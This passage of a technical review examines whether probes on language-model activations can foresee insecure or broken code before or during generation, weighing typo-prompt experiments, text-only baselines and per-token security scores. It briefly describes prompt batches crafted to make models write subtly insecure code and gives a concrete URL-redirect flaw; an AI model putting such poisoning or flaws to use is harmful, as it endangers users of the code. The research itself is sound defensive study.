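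We can check this using the paper's appendix, where the researchers also trained probes to predict only whether the code would work, regardless of its security. The families still differ, with 0.731 for input handling and 0.675 for secure defaults (p = 0.031).

Fifteen tasks have a score on both targets. Their mean AUC is 0.71 for "functional and secure" and 0.69 for "functional", and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.80. The probe mostly predicts secure code well on the same tasks where it predicts working code well. The explanation about early structure could still be right, since a function's structure also affects whether it works, but it would then be a finding about code in general. There is little evidence for a separate security signal. A cleaner test would exclude the broken programs and measure how well the probe separates secure from insecure code among the rest.

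### Two families drawn by hand

The researchers acknowledge that they sorted the tasks by hand and that the grouping needs independent confirmation. The paper introduces the families by describing where the highest and lowest AUCs cluster, so the researchers may have based the grouping on the scores. If so, p = 0.009 is too favourable, because the test assumes that they fixed the groups before seeing the scores.

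The resource exhaustion task has the highest score, but it may not belong in its family of tasks. Its function searches a text for a pattern supplied by the caller. Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected answers to this task from three families of newer models. The earlier models searched for the pattern as plain text, while the newest ones treated it as a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. Treating it this way lets an attacker choose a pattern and a text that keep the computer busy for a very long time. The code's safety therefore depends on one choice of search method, which looks more like a setting than a missing check.

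Slow regular expressions are in the other family. MITRE's *CWE-1333* entry describes much the same attack, in which crafted inputs cause a spike in processor use. Vulnerability databases don't separate the two cleanly either. *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (2026) found 330 published flaws of this kind under CWE-1333, 142 under the general entry for resource exhaustion and 19 under improper input validation.

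Putting both tasks in the same family weakens the result, raising p to about 0.03 if that family is input handling and to about 0.05 if it is secure defaults. The gap remains, but it depends noticeably on which family one task is assigned to.

The paper counts nine CWEs in each family, but each row is a coding task, and some tasks are closely related. Two involve server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address the attacker chooses, and another two involve weak keys. Santos de Moura and colleagues warn that several CWEs in the benchmark rest on only one or two tasks, so a score for "SQL injection" may reflect one exercise more than SQL injection in general. The individual scores are also noisy. For a prompt with 100 tokens, the test set has about 360 versions, and if only 10% are in the rarer class, the standard error of a single AUC is about 0.05.

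### Does the probe know where the typo was?

For every test prompt, 17 other prompts have an edit to the same token, and a random 80/20 split puts 13 or 14 of them in the training set. The paper describes its split only as stratified, meaning that both parts have the same mix of outcomes, and does not mention keeping edits to the same token together. A probe could therefore learn that edits around token 26 tend to lead to insecure code, without detecting anything about the code to come.

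How much would that be worth? Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens. At ten of them, 9 of the 18 edits change the outcome from secure to insecure, and at the other ninety only 1 in 18 does. These numbers are invented, but they give 180 insecure outcomes out of 1,800, which is just enough to pass the study's threshold. A lookup table that knows only which token changed gives the edits at the ten sensitive tokens a high score and all others a low one. Half of the insecure outcomes get the high score, as do only 90 of the 1,620 secure ones, so its AUC is

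0.5 × (1530/1620) + ½ × 0.5 ≈ 0.72

where the second term is the half credit for ties. That is about what the real probes achieved.

The real data partly fit this pattern. The edits that change the outcome are concentrated at a few positions, and at some of these, such as the worked examples in the comment, at least 70% of the edits change it. For most tasks, though, only a few of the 18 edits at any one position have an effect. Knowing the position would help less for those tasks, because the effect depends on the exact edit.

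It is also unclear whether the last activation still carries a trace of the typo's location. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi measured how ordinary typos affect probes that detect malicious prompts. The vector their probe reads turned by 43° to 56° at the altered token, but the effect fell below 15% within about ten tokens. Most edits in a 120-token prompt are much further from the end than that. Still, about three typos per message lowered one probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points. In the study of insecure code, the prompts for a task are identical apart from the edit, so even a faint trace might stand out.

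One could settle the matter by holding out whole token positions or by comparing the probe with a baseline given only which token changed and how. The paper reports neither check, nor any other text-only baseline. Related studies show that such controls are practical. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, compared a prompt probe for code correctness with a predictor that uses only the prompt's length. Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA*, probed finished functions and found that keeping whole software projects out of the training data lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points. The drop could be larger for typos, since two edits to the same word are more alike than two functions from the same project.

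### What the design rules out, and what it leaves out

Despite these doubts, the study avoids the most common problem with prompt probes. Each probe's data covers a single model, task and programming language, so the probe can't score well by recognising that tar functions are often insecure or that C is riskier than Python. Prompt length also barely varies. Anything the probe detects must come from small differences between nearly identical requests.

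The 10% threshold narrows the sample because it excludes tasks for which a model writes insecure code regardless of the typo. This probably explains why log injection and header injection have scores on the "functional" target but not on "functional and secure". In both weaknesses, the code fails to remove line breaks from untrusted input. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that nearly all working programs for these tasks were insecure, in almost every model they tested. Anyone who knows the past results for such a task can predict the outcome without a probe. The 0.70 applies to tasks where the outcome is sensitive to the prompt's wording.

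The claim in the paper's abstract that input-handling flaws "can be caught before generation" goes further than the results. Each probe covers one request to one model, and training it requires testing well over a thousand answers to that request. A developer who had those answers could just use one that passed. The accuracy is also modest. An AUC of 0.753 is only about halfway between chance (0.5) and 1.0, the maximum possible at temperature 0. The researchers found that typos still affect the code at temperature 0.8, but they trained the probes only on results from temperature 0.

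### Other uses of the prompt

The study came out in May 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated it as of early December. Lbath and Amini cite it, but their own probe works only on the finished function. Yan and Yao average over the tokens of the response, so their probes can't test prediction from the prompt alone either.

*DeepGuard* (2026) does put a signal from the prompt to use. It runs the prompt through the model once, and a trained analyser scores the activation at each token, with higher scores for safer-looking ones. The method then changes the odds of every token the model might write:

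bias = (1 − average prompt score) × token prior

The token prior records how strongly each token is associated with secure or vulnerable code, on a scale from −1 to 1. A risky-looking prompt leads to a stronger push towards tokens typical of secure code. The prompt score only sets the strength of this push, so any gain in security doesn't show how well the score would predict an insecure program. *DeepGuard* calls the score a "coarse indicator".

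The text of a request is enough to tell which security mistakes are likely to matter, even without activations. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a language model reads the request and names the CWEs most likely to matter, and a second step passes these to the model that writes the code. With this help, 91.2% of the code was safe, compared with 44.2% when the warnings named random CWEs. Predicting whether a particular model will make one of these mistakes on a particular attempt is a different problem.

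Sometimes the prompt already includes the code that leads to the flaw. One of CWEval's Python prompts imports an unsafe loader for YAML, a format for configuration files. In the answers that Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected, every program that used this loader was insecure. One in five called the safe function instead, and all of those were secure. Coding agents, which work inside existing projects, face the same problem on a larger scale. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents on identical tasks placed next to either secure or insecure code, with 96 web backend tasks and 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. The agents copied flaws from the surrounding code into their own. A probe that reads the end of such a prompt might do well just because the prompt includes insecure code, so a fair text-only baseline would need that code as input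 too.

Predicting the effect of a single, harmless-looking prompt is harder. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) is about prompts that lead a model to write subtly insecure code, such as a query built from unfiltered input. According to the paper, no existing method reliably detects these prompts. Its own method combines weak evidence across a batch of prompts to test whether the batch contains malicious ones.

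Newer models also put more text between the prompt and the program. *SecReason* (2026) found that models that write out their reasoning before they answer draft insecure code early in that reasoning. A probe at the last prompt token, before the reasoning starts, would have to predict the reasoning as well as the code. Sternfeld and colleagues tried their typos on one such model, gpt-oss-120B, and its code changed about as readily as the other models' code, but they did not probe its activations.

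## Does an early signal describe the coming code or only the task?

A prompt can show that a task is risky without revealing anything about the program the model will write. For insecure code, there is too little evidence to say how much of a good prediction score comes from the task alone. Researchers have made more progress on the related question of whether a model's code will work.

### Predicting whether code will pass its tests

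Di Cicco gave 444 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, to a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model made one attempt at each problem, and 40.1% of its programs passed the tests. Di Cicco then trained a probe to predict from the activation at the last prompt token whether each program would pass. The probe's mean AUC over 50 random splits into training and test problems was 0.881. Di Cicco chose the probe's layer using only the training problems, so the choice could not inflate the AUC.

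The AUC of 0.881 is well above the 0.70 from the typo study, but the two figures measure different things. The typo study compared near-identical requests for a single task. Here each task has one program, so the AUC compares only programs for different tasks, and λ, the share of same-task comparisons in the formula from *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, is zero. A predictor based only on how hard each problem is for this model could therefore reach 0.881 without any information about the code.

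The probe may also have predicted answer length. Di Cicco stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, so a problem that needed a long answer was more likely to count as a failure, even if the model's approach was correct.

### Removing the effect of prompt length

Prompt length alone predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.657, perhaps because harder problems tend to have longer descriptions. To check whether the probe was just measuring length, Di Cicco used a method called residualisation:

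1. Take one of the 2,560 numbers in the activation and fit a straight line that predicts it from the number of prompt tokens, using only the training problems.
2. For every problem, subtract the line's prediction from the actual number.
3. Do the same for the other 2,559 numbers.
4. Train and test the probe on what is left.

Suppose the fitted line for one activation value is 0.5 + 0.002 × prompt length in tokens. For a 400-token prompt, it predicts 1.3. If the actual value is 1.5, the probe receives the difference, 0.2. Across the training problems, these differences have no linear correlation with prompt length, and neither does any weighted sum of them, so a linear probe has no linear length signal to learn from.

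After residualisation on length, the AUC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842, so the probe was detecting much more than length. But residualisation removes only the factor the researcher chooses, and problems of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty. LiveCodeBench labels its problems easy, medium or hard, but Di Cicco does not report the performance of a predictor given only this label, which would have been a more demanding baseline.

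The exact figures may also depend on details of the set-up. An earlier version of the paper gave a first-attempt pass rate of 14.0% and an AUC of about 0.72 for prompt length, and the current version doesn't explain the change.

For maths problems, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* shows how much a fuller description of the task can predict. Its baseline used the human difficulty rating, the topic, five simple counts from the problem text and the model's name, and reached an AUC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of the model's reasoning raised the AUC to 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain from −0.05 to +0.17. The test set had only 17 problems, so a moderate gain is still possible. On 192,000 public answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a difficulty measure that ignored the answer's text reached an AUC of 0.873, about as high as published probes.

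### Words against activations

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared prompt probes with a better text-only baseline. It uses TF-IDF, which represents a prompt by its words and gives the most weight to words that are common in that prompt but rare in others. The baseline ignores word order and uses no activations. These are the AUCs for three models on LiveCodeBench:

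| Model | Problems solved | Activations | Words | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probe is only slightly better than the word counts for the two Qwen models, and slightly worse for the third model. The Qwen models solved only about 50 of the 341 test problems, so a gap of 0.05 is not very certain. Prompt length is a weak baseline, because a probe can beat it by 0.2 or more and still do no better than word counts.

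The label in this experiment is also a property of the task. A problem counts as solved if at least one of five attempts is correct, so even a perfect prediction of the label wouldn't show which attempts are correct.

On mathematics, the activations do seem to add information beyond the word baseline. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to predict how often a model would succeed on about 3,000 problems from AMC, a school maths contest. For two Qwen maths models, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual success rates, compared with 0.47 for the word baseline. For another model, gpt-oss-20b, the probe also predicted failures better than a difficulty rating based on students' results. So the signal partly reflects which problems are hard for the particular model. The study's baselines don't include a second language model, so we don't know whether one could predict the same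 thing by reading the prompt, as Gemma could for most of Llama's answer distributions.

### Ten programs for one problem

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) measured prediction across problems and within a problem separately. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write ten programs for each of 454 LiveCodeBench problems, in Python, C++ and Java. All programs for a problem went into the same data split, so the probes never saw a test problem during training. They then calculated one AUC over all programs and another that compared only programs for the same problem.

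| Model | Activation | All programs | Same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | last prompt token | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | last token of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| gpt-oss-20b | last prompt token | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss-20b | last token of the code | 0.864 | 0.781 |

At the last prompt token, the same-problem score should be exactly 0.5, so the small deviations probably come from rounding when the researchers recomputed the activations.

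For Qwen3-Coder, the probe at the prompt does almost as well over all programs as the probe that has the finished code. Only the same-problem scores show that the code adds a little information.

Reading a few tokens of the answer may not help much either. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.84 for predicting the outcome after only four tokens of reasoning. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* rebuilt a probe of this kind on public data. Its AUC at four tokens was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, where it stayed at chance at all ten positions tested. Training a probe specifically to separate attempts at the same problem gave a small average effect, mostly from three problems.

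*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* found a similar pattern without using activations. It measured how strongly five reasoning models favoured their most likely next tokens. This certainty separated easy questions from hard ones early in an answer. It also separated right from wrong answers to the same question, but more weakly and mostly near the end.

### When the model reasons first

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on mathematics at three reasoning settings to see how written-out reasoning affects prediction from the prompt. From the low setting to the high one, the average AUC of a linear probe on the prompt fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's accuracy on MATH, the largest benchmark, rose from 86.6% to 92.0%.

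The average covers the first three benchmarks in this table, and it hides large differences between them:

| Benchmark | Test problems | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

At the high setting, the model solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the probe's score of 0.375 depends entirely on how it ranked the two failures. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The AMC result is better evidence of a real decline because it comes from nearly 3,000 problems.

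A small neural network reached an average of 0.76 at the high setting, so the researchers suggest that the information is still present there but in a less linear form. That average also depends on AIME, where the network scored 0.858. On MATH and GSM8K, the network did worse than the linear probe.

On LiveCodeBench, the probe's AUC showed no clear decline across the three settings (0.71, 0.67 and 0.69). The share of problems solved also changed little with longer reasoning, rising from 77% to 79%.

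Long reasoning should generally make outcomes harder to predict from the prompt. The model works out part of the answer in the reasoning text, so the prompt activation can't contain the result. In an experiment in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model that had to answer immediately after reading the question was right 1.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 14% after two steps of its own reasoning, 27% after three and 56% after the full reasoning. A probe on the prompt can at best estimate how such reasoning usually turns out. If the software samples the reasoning at random, each step can also change the outcome.

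Reasoning can also lower the best possible AUC by making success rates more similar across tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the other half. The best possible AUC is then 0.80, as in the earlier example. If reasoning raises the rates to 70% and 90%, the best possible AUC drops to 0.66, mainly because 44% of the successes now come from the harder half, up from 20%. The AMC results fit this explanation. The word baseline's AUC also fell, from 0.69 to 0.63, while a probe for the human difficulty rating worked about equally well at every setting. The activations still contained the problem's difficulty, but difficulty predicted this model's failures less well.

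*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) found that a probe could predict whether step-by-step reasoning would succeed before the model wrote the first token, and that reading the later steps sometimes didn't improve the prediction. This suggests that an early signal can describe the coming answer. However, the experiments used temperature 0, where the prompt fixes the whole answer. Each question therefore had only one answer, and the probe may have been recognising easy questions.

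For insecure code, the effect would depend on what the reasoning changes. If malicious archives come up in the reasoning in some attempts but not others, whether the code will be insecure is less settled at the prompt than one would expect from the request. If they never come up, the reasoning doesn't change the risk.

### A new language or a new benchmark

Part of the signal that prompt probes detect is specific to the programming language. When Campos and colleagues trained probes on one language and tested them on new problems in another, the AUC at the last prompt token fell from 0.891 to 0.755 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.720 to 0.669 for gpt-oss-20b. A probe that detected only the difficulty of the problem should work equally well on the same kinds of problems in either language. The drop may be due to how the prompts look, or to the fact that a problem that is easy in Python can be hard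 in C++.

Probes that read the finished code along with a question about whether it was correct had similar losses after the change of language. Their scores fell from 0.878 to 0.790 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.859 to 0.693 for gpt-oss-20b. The model's own probability of answering "Yes" was a weaker predictor at first, scoring 0.759 and 0.696, but its scores fell by less than 0.01. For gpt-oss-20b, no trained method was significantly better than this simple measure after the change.

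Switching to a different benchmark hurt the probes' performance less than the raw scores suggest. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks that use software libraries, but even a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reached only 0.688. Campos and colleagues attribute this successful transfer largely to the probes' ability to recognise problems on which the model tends to fail.

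Picking the right program within a task seems to transfer less well. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction in the activations that separates correct from incorrect finished programs. They tested 576 combinations of models, data and methods on how often each picked the correct program out of four for the same task, where guessing would score 25%. On BigCodeBench, the average was 52% when the direction came from the same benchmark, 35% when it came from another set of Python problems, and 22% when it came from tasks written by a language model. The drop was smaller on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, from 50% to 43% and 42%. No single set-up was best for both benchmarks.

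Ribeiro and colleagues also trained on pairs made by taking a correct program and introducing one small fault, such as a changed operator or a deleted statement, so that the two versions differed in nothing else. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction separated new pairs of this kind 83.3% of the time. But when used to choose among programs that models had written independently, it was right only 19.6% of the time, below chance. About a third of the shortfall came from choosing the wrong layer. On HumanEval, training on these pairs did much less harm, giving 47.6% compared with 52.8% for ordinary training data.

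This matters for security probes because a vulnerable function and its repaired version also differ by a small edit, like the two tar functions. A probe that scores well on such pairs may not be able to judge code that a model writes from scratch.

### What would count as foreseeing a vulnerability?

If a probe gives every request to unpack an archive a high score and every request to sort a list a low one, its scores correctly identify the riskier task, but a security engineer could do the same by reading the request.

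A probe would be more informative if, before the model wrote any code, it could estimate the risk of insecure code for that particular model and prompt better than a good predictor that has only the text. If it gave many different requests a risk of 35% and about 35% of the resulting programs were insecure, that would be a forecast, though it would not show which programs would be insecure.

To predict a particular vulnerability, a probe must distinguish secure from insecure attempts at the same task before the flaw appears. A probe on the prompt can do this only if the prompts differ, as they did in the typo study. If the prompts are identical, the probe has to use activations from after the programs diverge. A high AUC from a probe on the prompt, measured across a mixture of tasks, is therefore not evidence that the model's activations contain the coming vulnerability.

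Forecasts about tasks can still be useful. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each maths problem to one of five model configurations, weighing the predicted chance of success against the cost. On MATH, this reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56, compared with 92.0% for $40 when every problem went to the most expensive configuration. A similar system could send risky coding requests to a stronger model or a security reviewer, even if it could not predict what the code would look like.

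The correctness results apply only partly to security, because insecure code often works. The tests in these studies check whether a program does what the task asks, and the short tar function would pass them. Even if the directions for correct and secure code partly overlap, the correctness and security labels differ for programs that work but are insecure, which matter most here. The *SPLASH* results suggest that a security signal, like a correctness signal, may reflect the task instead of the coming code, with the type of weakness playing much the same role as task difficulty.

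A task's difficulty could be a misleading guide to the security of the code. Unpacking an archive takes a few lines of Python, and a capable model's code will rarely fail a normal test. A probe that accurately predicts test failures should therefore give this request a low score, even if most of the programs let an attacker overwrite files.

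## Does a warning appear while the model is writing, before the vulnerable line?

Once the model starts writing code, a probe can read activations from that code as well as from the prompt. But direct evidence is scarcest for the code between the first line and the vulnerable one. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have aligned probe scores with the token where the flaw begins, so nobody knows how many tokens of warning a probe could give.

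### A security score for every token

Wendlinger and colleagues come closest to testing this. They find a direction for "secure code" in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, then score each token by how far its activation points that way.

Each prompt for finding the direction shows a question and two versions of the same code, one secure and one insecure, labelled (A) and (B). The researchers append the letter of the secure version and record the activation at that letter. Then they do the same with the letter of the insecure version. Nothing else in the prompt changes, and the direction is the average difference:

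v = average of [h(prompt + secure letter) − h(prompt + insecure letter)]

The secure version is (A) in about half of the prompts, so the difference between the letters cancels out. About 50 prompts, built from a synthetic dataset of vulnerable and corrected snippets, are enough. Of the three layers plotted (5, 15 and 25), layer 15 separated the secure and insecure answers most clearly.

They compare each token's layer-15 activation h with this direction using cosine similarity:

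cos(v, h) = (v · h) / (|v| × |h|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths do not affect the result.

The main example is a pair of Python functions that hash passwords, one securely and one with MD5. The researchers coloured the three tokens most similar to the security direction, which were all in the secure function, and the three least similar, which were all in the insecure one.

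This display marks only the six most extreme tokens, so it doesn't show whether the similarity was already falling a line earlier. Also, a low score at `md5` reflects recognition rather than advance warning, because the model has already read that token.

The direction may also respond to the word "md5" rather than to the danger. A text search would mark the same place. Code that uses MD5 harmlessly, for example to name cache files, could test this. If the score fell there too, the direction would mostly be responding to the word.

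### Aware, but when?

Wendlinger and colleagues' results suggest that code models' activations distinguish secure from insecure code, but they don't show whether this happens before the model writes a flaw. The direction comes from prompts that already contain both finished versions, and the marked tokens are already in the text. The results would look the same if a flaw became readable in the activations only after the model wrote it, so they aren't enough to support the conclusion that models are "often aware" of security flaws while generating them.

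*SPLASH* takes nearly the opposite view, that security knowledge is "inactive during code generation". It argues that a capable model can often point out a flaw when asked to review the code, yet writes the flaw anyway. The two views are compatible because an activation can contain information that doesn't affect the next token. Neither study measured what the activations contain before the model writes the flaw.

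When models reason in writing, some of the evidence is in plain text. *SecReason* searched the reasoning of six open models for words beginning with "secur" or "vulnerab". Among working programs written after reasoning that included such a word, between 5% and 61% were still insecure, depending on the model and benchmark.

In one case, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a subdomain supplied by the user. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the characters `#` and `?` make a subdomain invalid. The check it then drafted covered only slashes and empty strings, so an attacker could enter `evil.com#` and redirect the request to `evil.com`. The model had stated the relevant fact well before the vulnerable line but didn't use it. A probe that only detected whether the model had considered the attack would have wrongly rated this program as safe.

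Reasoning also makes "before the vulnerable line" ambiguous, because the model may already have written that line in a draft while reasoning. In the *SecReason* experiments, between 52% and almost 100% of the lines in the final code had appeared word for word in a draft. On average, the draft closest to the final code ended between 203 and 6,028 tokens before the reasoning did. A probe that raises an alarm just before the vulnerable line in the final answer may therefore be detecting the same line in the draft. The alarm is a prediction only if it comes before the flaw first appears in a draft.

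*SecReason* checks drafted code with text rules and needs no activations. It applies the rules to each statement as soon as the statement is complete, and inserts a warning into the reasoning if a rule matches. For example, it ignores an unfinished `os.system(` until the model closes the call. The warning therefore comes after the model has written the flaw but before the user receives the code.

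### Can work on correctness fill the gap?

Researchers have compared token positions more systematically for code correctness than for security. To see how closely the two are related, Wendlinger and colleagues built a correctness direction by adding subtle bugs to working programs, and compared it with their security direction for Python:

| Model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.02 |
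| Llama 2 | 0.09 |
| CodeLlama | 0.19 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.44 |

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity about 0.016 (1/√4096) above or below zero, so the value for Llama 3.1 is about what unrelated directions would produce. The code models show more overlap, but even a similarity of 0.44 corresponds to an angle of 64°. A detector for broken code would probably be poor at detecting insecure code. The true overlap could be larger, though, since Ribeiro and colleagues found that directions learned from inserted bugs can fail on programs that models write independently.

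In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) present OPENIA, a method that trains a small neural network to predict whether code passes its tests from the activation at one position and layer. They tested the first and last tokens of each answer, which can belong to an explanation around the code, and the first and last tokens of the code itself. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

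In the final layer, the probe did best at the last code token, but the differences between positions were small. For Magicoder-7B on standalone tasks, all four positions scored between 0.74 and 0.78. Two of them are at or before the first code token, so the probe did nearly as well at the start of the code as at the end. As with the prompt probes of Campos and colleagues, it may mainly be detecting tasks that are hard for the model.

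The position mattered more in the first layer, where information has passed between positions only once. For Magicoder, F1 there was 0.70 at the last token of the answer, 30% higher than at the first code token. Each model has 32 layers, and the best for standalone tasks was layer 16 in CodeLlama, 20 in DeepSeek-Coder and 28 in Magicoder. Bui and colleagues suggest that their method could assess code before the model finishes writing it, but their experiments don't track how the score changes through the program.

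Largely the same group found that no single position works best for every model. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one set of Python problems and tested them on another. The last token of the answer worked best for DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder, and the last code token worked best for CodeLlama. Their method, AutoProbe, therefore takes activations from all four positions and several layers, and learns how much weight to give each.

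The AutoProbe paper also reports results for a single random token inside the answer. For CodeGemma-7B, this token gave an F1 of about 0.60, compared with 0.76 for the four boundary positions and about 0.70 for all tokens together. The lower score is weak evidence that the middle of a program contains little information, because a random position falls before the mistake in some programs and after it in others, and it is one token compared with four. A position chosen relative to the mistake could do much better.

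Vu and colleagues also tested security, using labels from two static analysers, CodeQL and Bandit. AutoProbe's accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 across six models. Classifiers based on CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two older models that read only the finished code, scored between 0.75 and 0.86. For each model, AutoProbe was 2 to 10 percentage points ahead of the better of these two classifiers, though a stronger code-only classifier might close part of that gap. AutoProbe reads both the beginning and the end of the answer, so its security scores don't show whether the signal appeared before the flaw.

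The useful signal may be concentrated in a few tokens. Lbath and Amini found that a probe that learned which tokens of a finished function to weight most was 4.2 percentage points more accurate than one that averaged them all. The heavily weighted tokens could be the flaw itself or later tokens that carry information about it. Comparing the weights with the known location of each flaw would be a simple next step.

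### Hesitation is a poor alarm

Another possible warning is that the model hesitates before it makes a security mistake. *SPLASH* measures this by how unlikely the model considered each token it wrote:

surprise(token) = −log P(token | text before it)

A token with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3. Ranking the statements of 4,091 insecure programs by this kind of uncertainty gave the 5% figure mentioned earlier. Even for the top three statements, the ranking did no better than chance:

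| Ranking | Vulnerable statement first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|
| By uncertainty | 5% | 26% |
| Random order | 9% | 26% |

A tool that paused generation where the model was least certain would therefore stop at the vulnerable statement less often than one that picked statements at random. Across all statements, uncertainty was weakly related to vulnerability (AUC 0.58). So vulnerable statements tend to be slightly more uncertain than others but are rarely the most uncertain in their program.

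Uncertainty is hardly better at identifying insecure programs. Its AUC was 0.61 overall, 0.47 on CWEval (the benchmark used in the typo study), and 0.40 for edits by coding agents. An AUC below 0.5 means the models tended to be more confident about insecure code than about secure code.

*SPLASH* gives the example of a model that hashes a password with plain `sha256(pw)`. The safer alternative, bcrypt with a random salt, is rarely among the likely continuations, so the model is unlikely to show much uncertainty at that point.

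In the location test, a statement counts as vulnerable only if the program failed its security test and a static analyser flagged that statement for the right type of weakness. Missing checks often have no pattern that an analyser can detect, so the results mostly describe flaws with a visibly dangerous line.

A probe could still give a warning even though the model's uncertainty failed to. Uncertainty reduces the activation to one number, which is equally low when the model is sure to write `md5` and when it is sure to write `sha256`. A probe uses the whole activation, so it could tell the two cases apart.

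### Checking the code at every token

Some methods already run security checks while the model writes. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained one probe for each of nine weakness types, using the activation at the last token of finished code samples. During generation, the method applies these probes to the activation at every new token. When one detects a risk, the method adds a vector to the activation to steer the model towards secure code.

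The method made the code of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B more secure, but this doesn't show that the probes detected flaws in advance. The added vector shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer, so it is strongest near the start, when the model has written little code for the probes to assess. The probes were also trained on complete samples and may respond unpredictably to half-written functions.

Checking every token also creates many opportunities for false alarms. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of positions in secure code, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 200-token function is

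1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Errors at neighbouring tokens are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would be lower, though running nine probes at once would raise it again. A good AUC on finished programs therefore does not guarantee a usable alarm during generation.

A model can also score unfinished code from the text alone. *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to rate each block of code, given the blocks before it. The rating is the probability that the block is secure minus the probability that it is vulnerable, so it ranges from −1 to 1. A sharp drop indicates that the latest block introduced a flaw.

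Most of the training labels come from comparing vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. Blocks that the repair changed are labelled vulnerable, and earlier blocks are labelled secure, even though the finished function is vulnerable. Training therefore rewards the scorer for reacting when the flaw appears and penalises it for warning earlier. A text scorer like this would still be a good baseline for testing whether a probe gives early warning.

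Yu and colleagues report that human experts, too, can spot flaws in unfinished code, needing only the first 40% to 60% of a program's tokens to identify flaws such as path traversal. The experts reportedly became suspicious at around 40%, for example when they saw unchecked user input, and confirmed the flaw at around 60%, when a dangerous call appeared. These percentages measure progress through the program, not distance to the flaw, so they don't show how long before the flaw a warning appears either. But the experts' early suspicion suggests that the visible text sometimes contains a warning before the dangerous call.

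### The prediction still to be tested

Sternfeld and colleagues propose testing this directly with probes that read activations during generation. If the model leaves "secure defaults" choices, such as an algorithm or a key length, until the relevant line, these probes should predict those choices better than the prompt probes did. They should predict missing checks about as well as the prompt probes did.

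The first half of this prediction is almost certain to hold right before the choice. Suppose the model has written `hashlib.` and will continue with either `md5` or `sha256`, each a single token. At temperature 0, it writes `md5` if

(w_md5 − w_sha256) · LN(h) > 0

where h is the final-layer activation at the dot, LN rescales it, and each w is the set of weights that gives one token its score. This is a linear rule, so a linear probe on the rescaled activation could predict the choice perfectly. But so could anyone who looked at the model's next-token probabilities. A useful experiment would have to show how many tokens earlier the prediction still works, and whether it beats a predictor that reads only the text.

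Yan and Yao's results are at least consistent with a late local choice. Their probes worked best in layers 9 to 11 for path traversal and three kinds of injection or unsafe data loading, but in the final layer for missing certificate checks, where the mistake can be a single setting such as `verify=False`. However, these probes averaged over the whole response, so the best layer doesn't show at which token the signal appeared.

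The second half of the prediction is more doubtful. In the tar example, a line that starts with `tar` instead of `for` gives some evidence about the missing check. A probe that reads the activation there can use this evidence, which was not in the prompt, so scores for missing checks should rise too. They would stay the same only if the prompt activation already contained nearly everything a probe could use, which seems unlikely given the prompt probes' mean AUC of 0.753 on these flaws.

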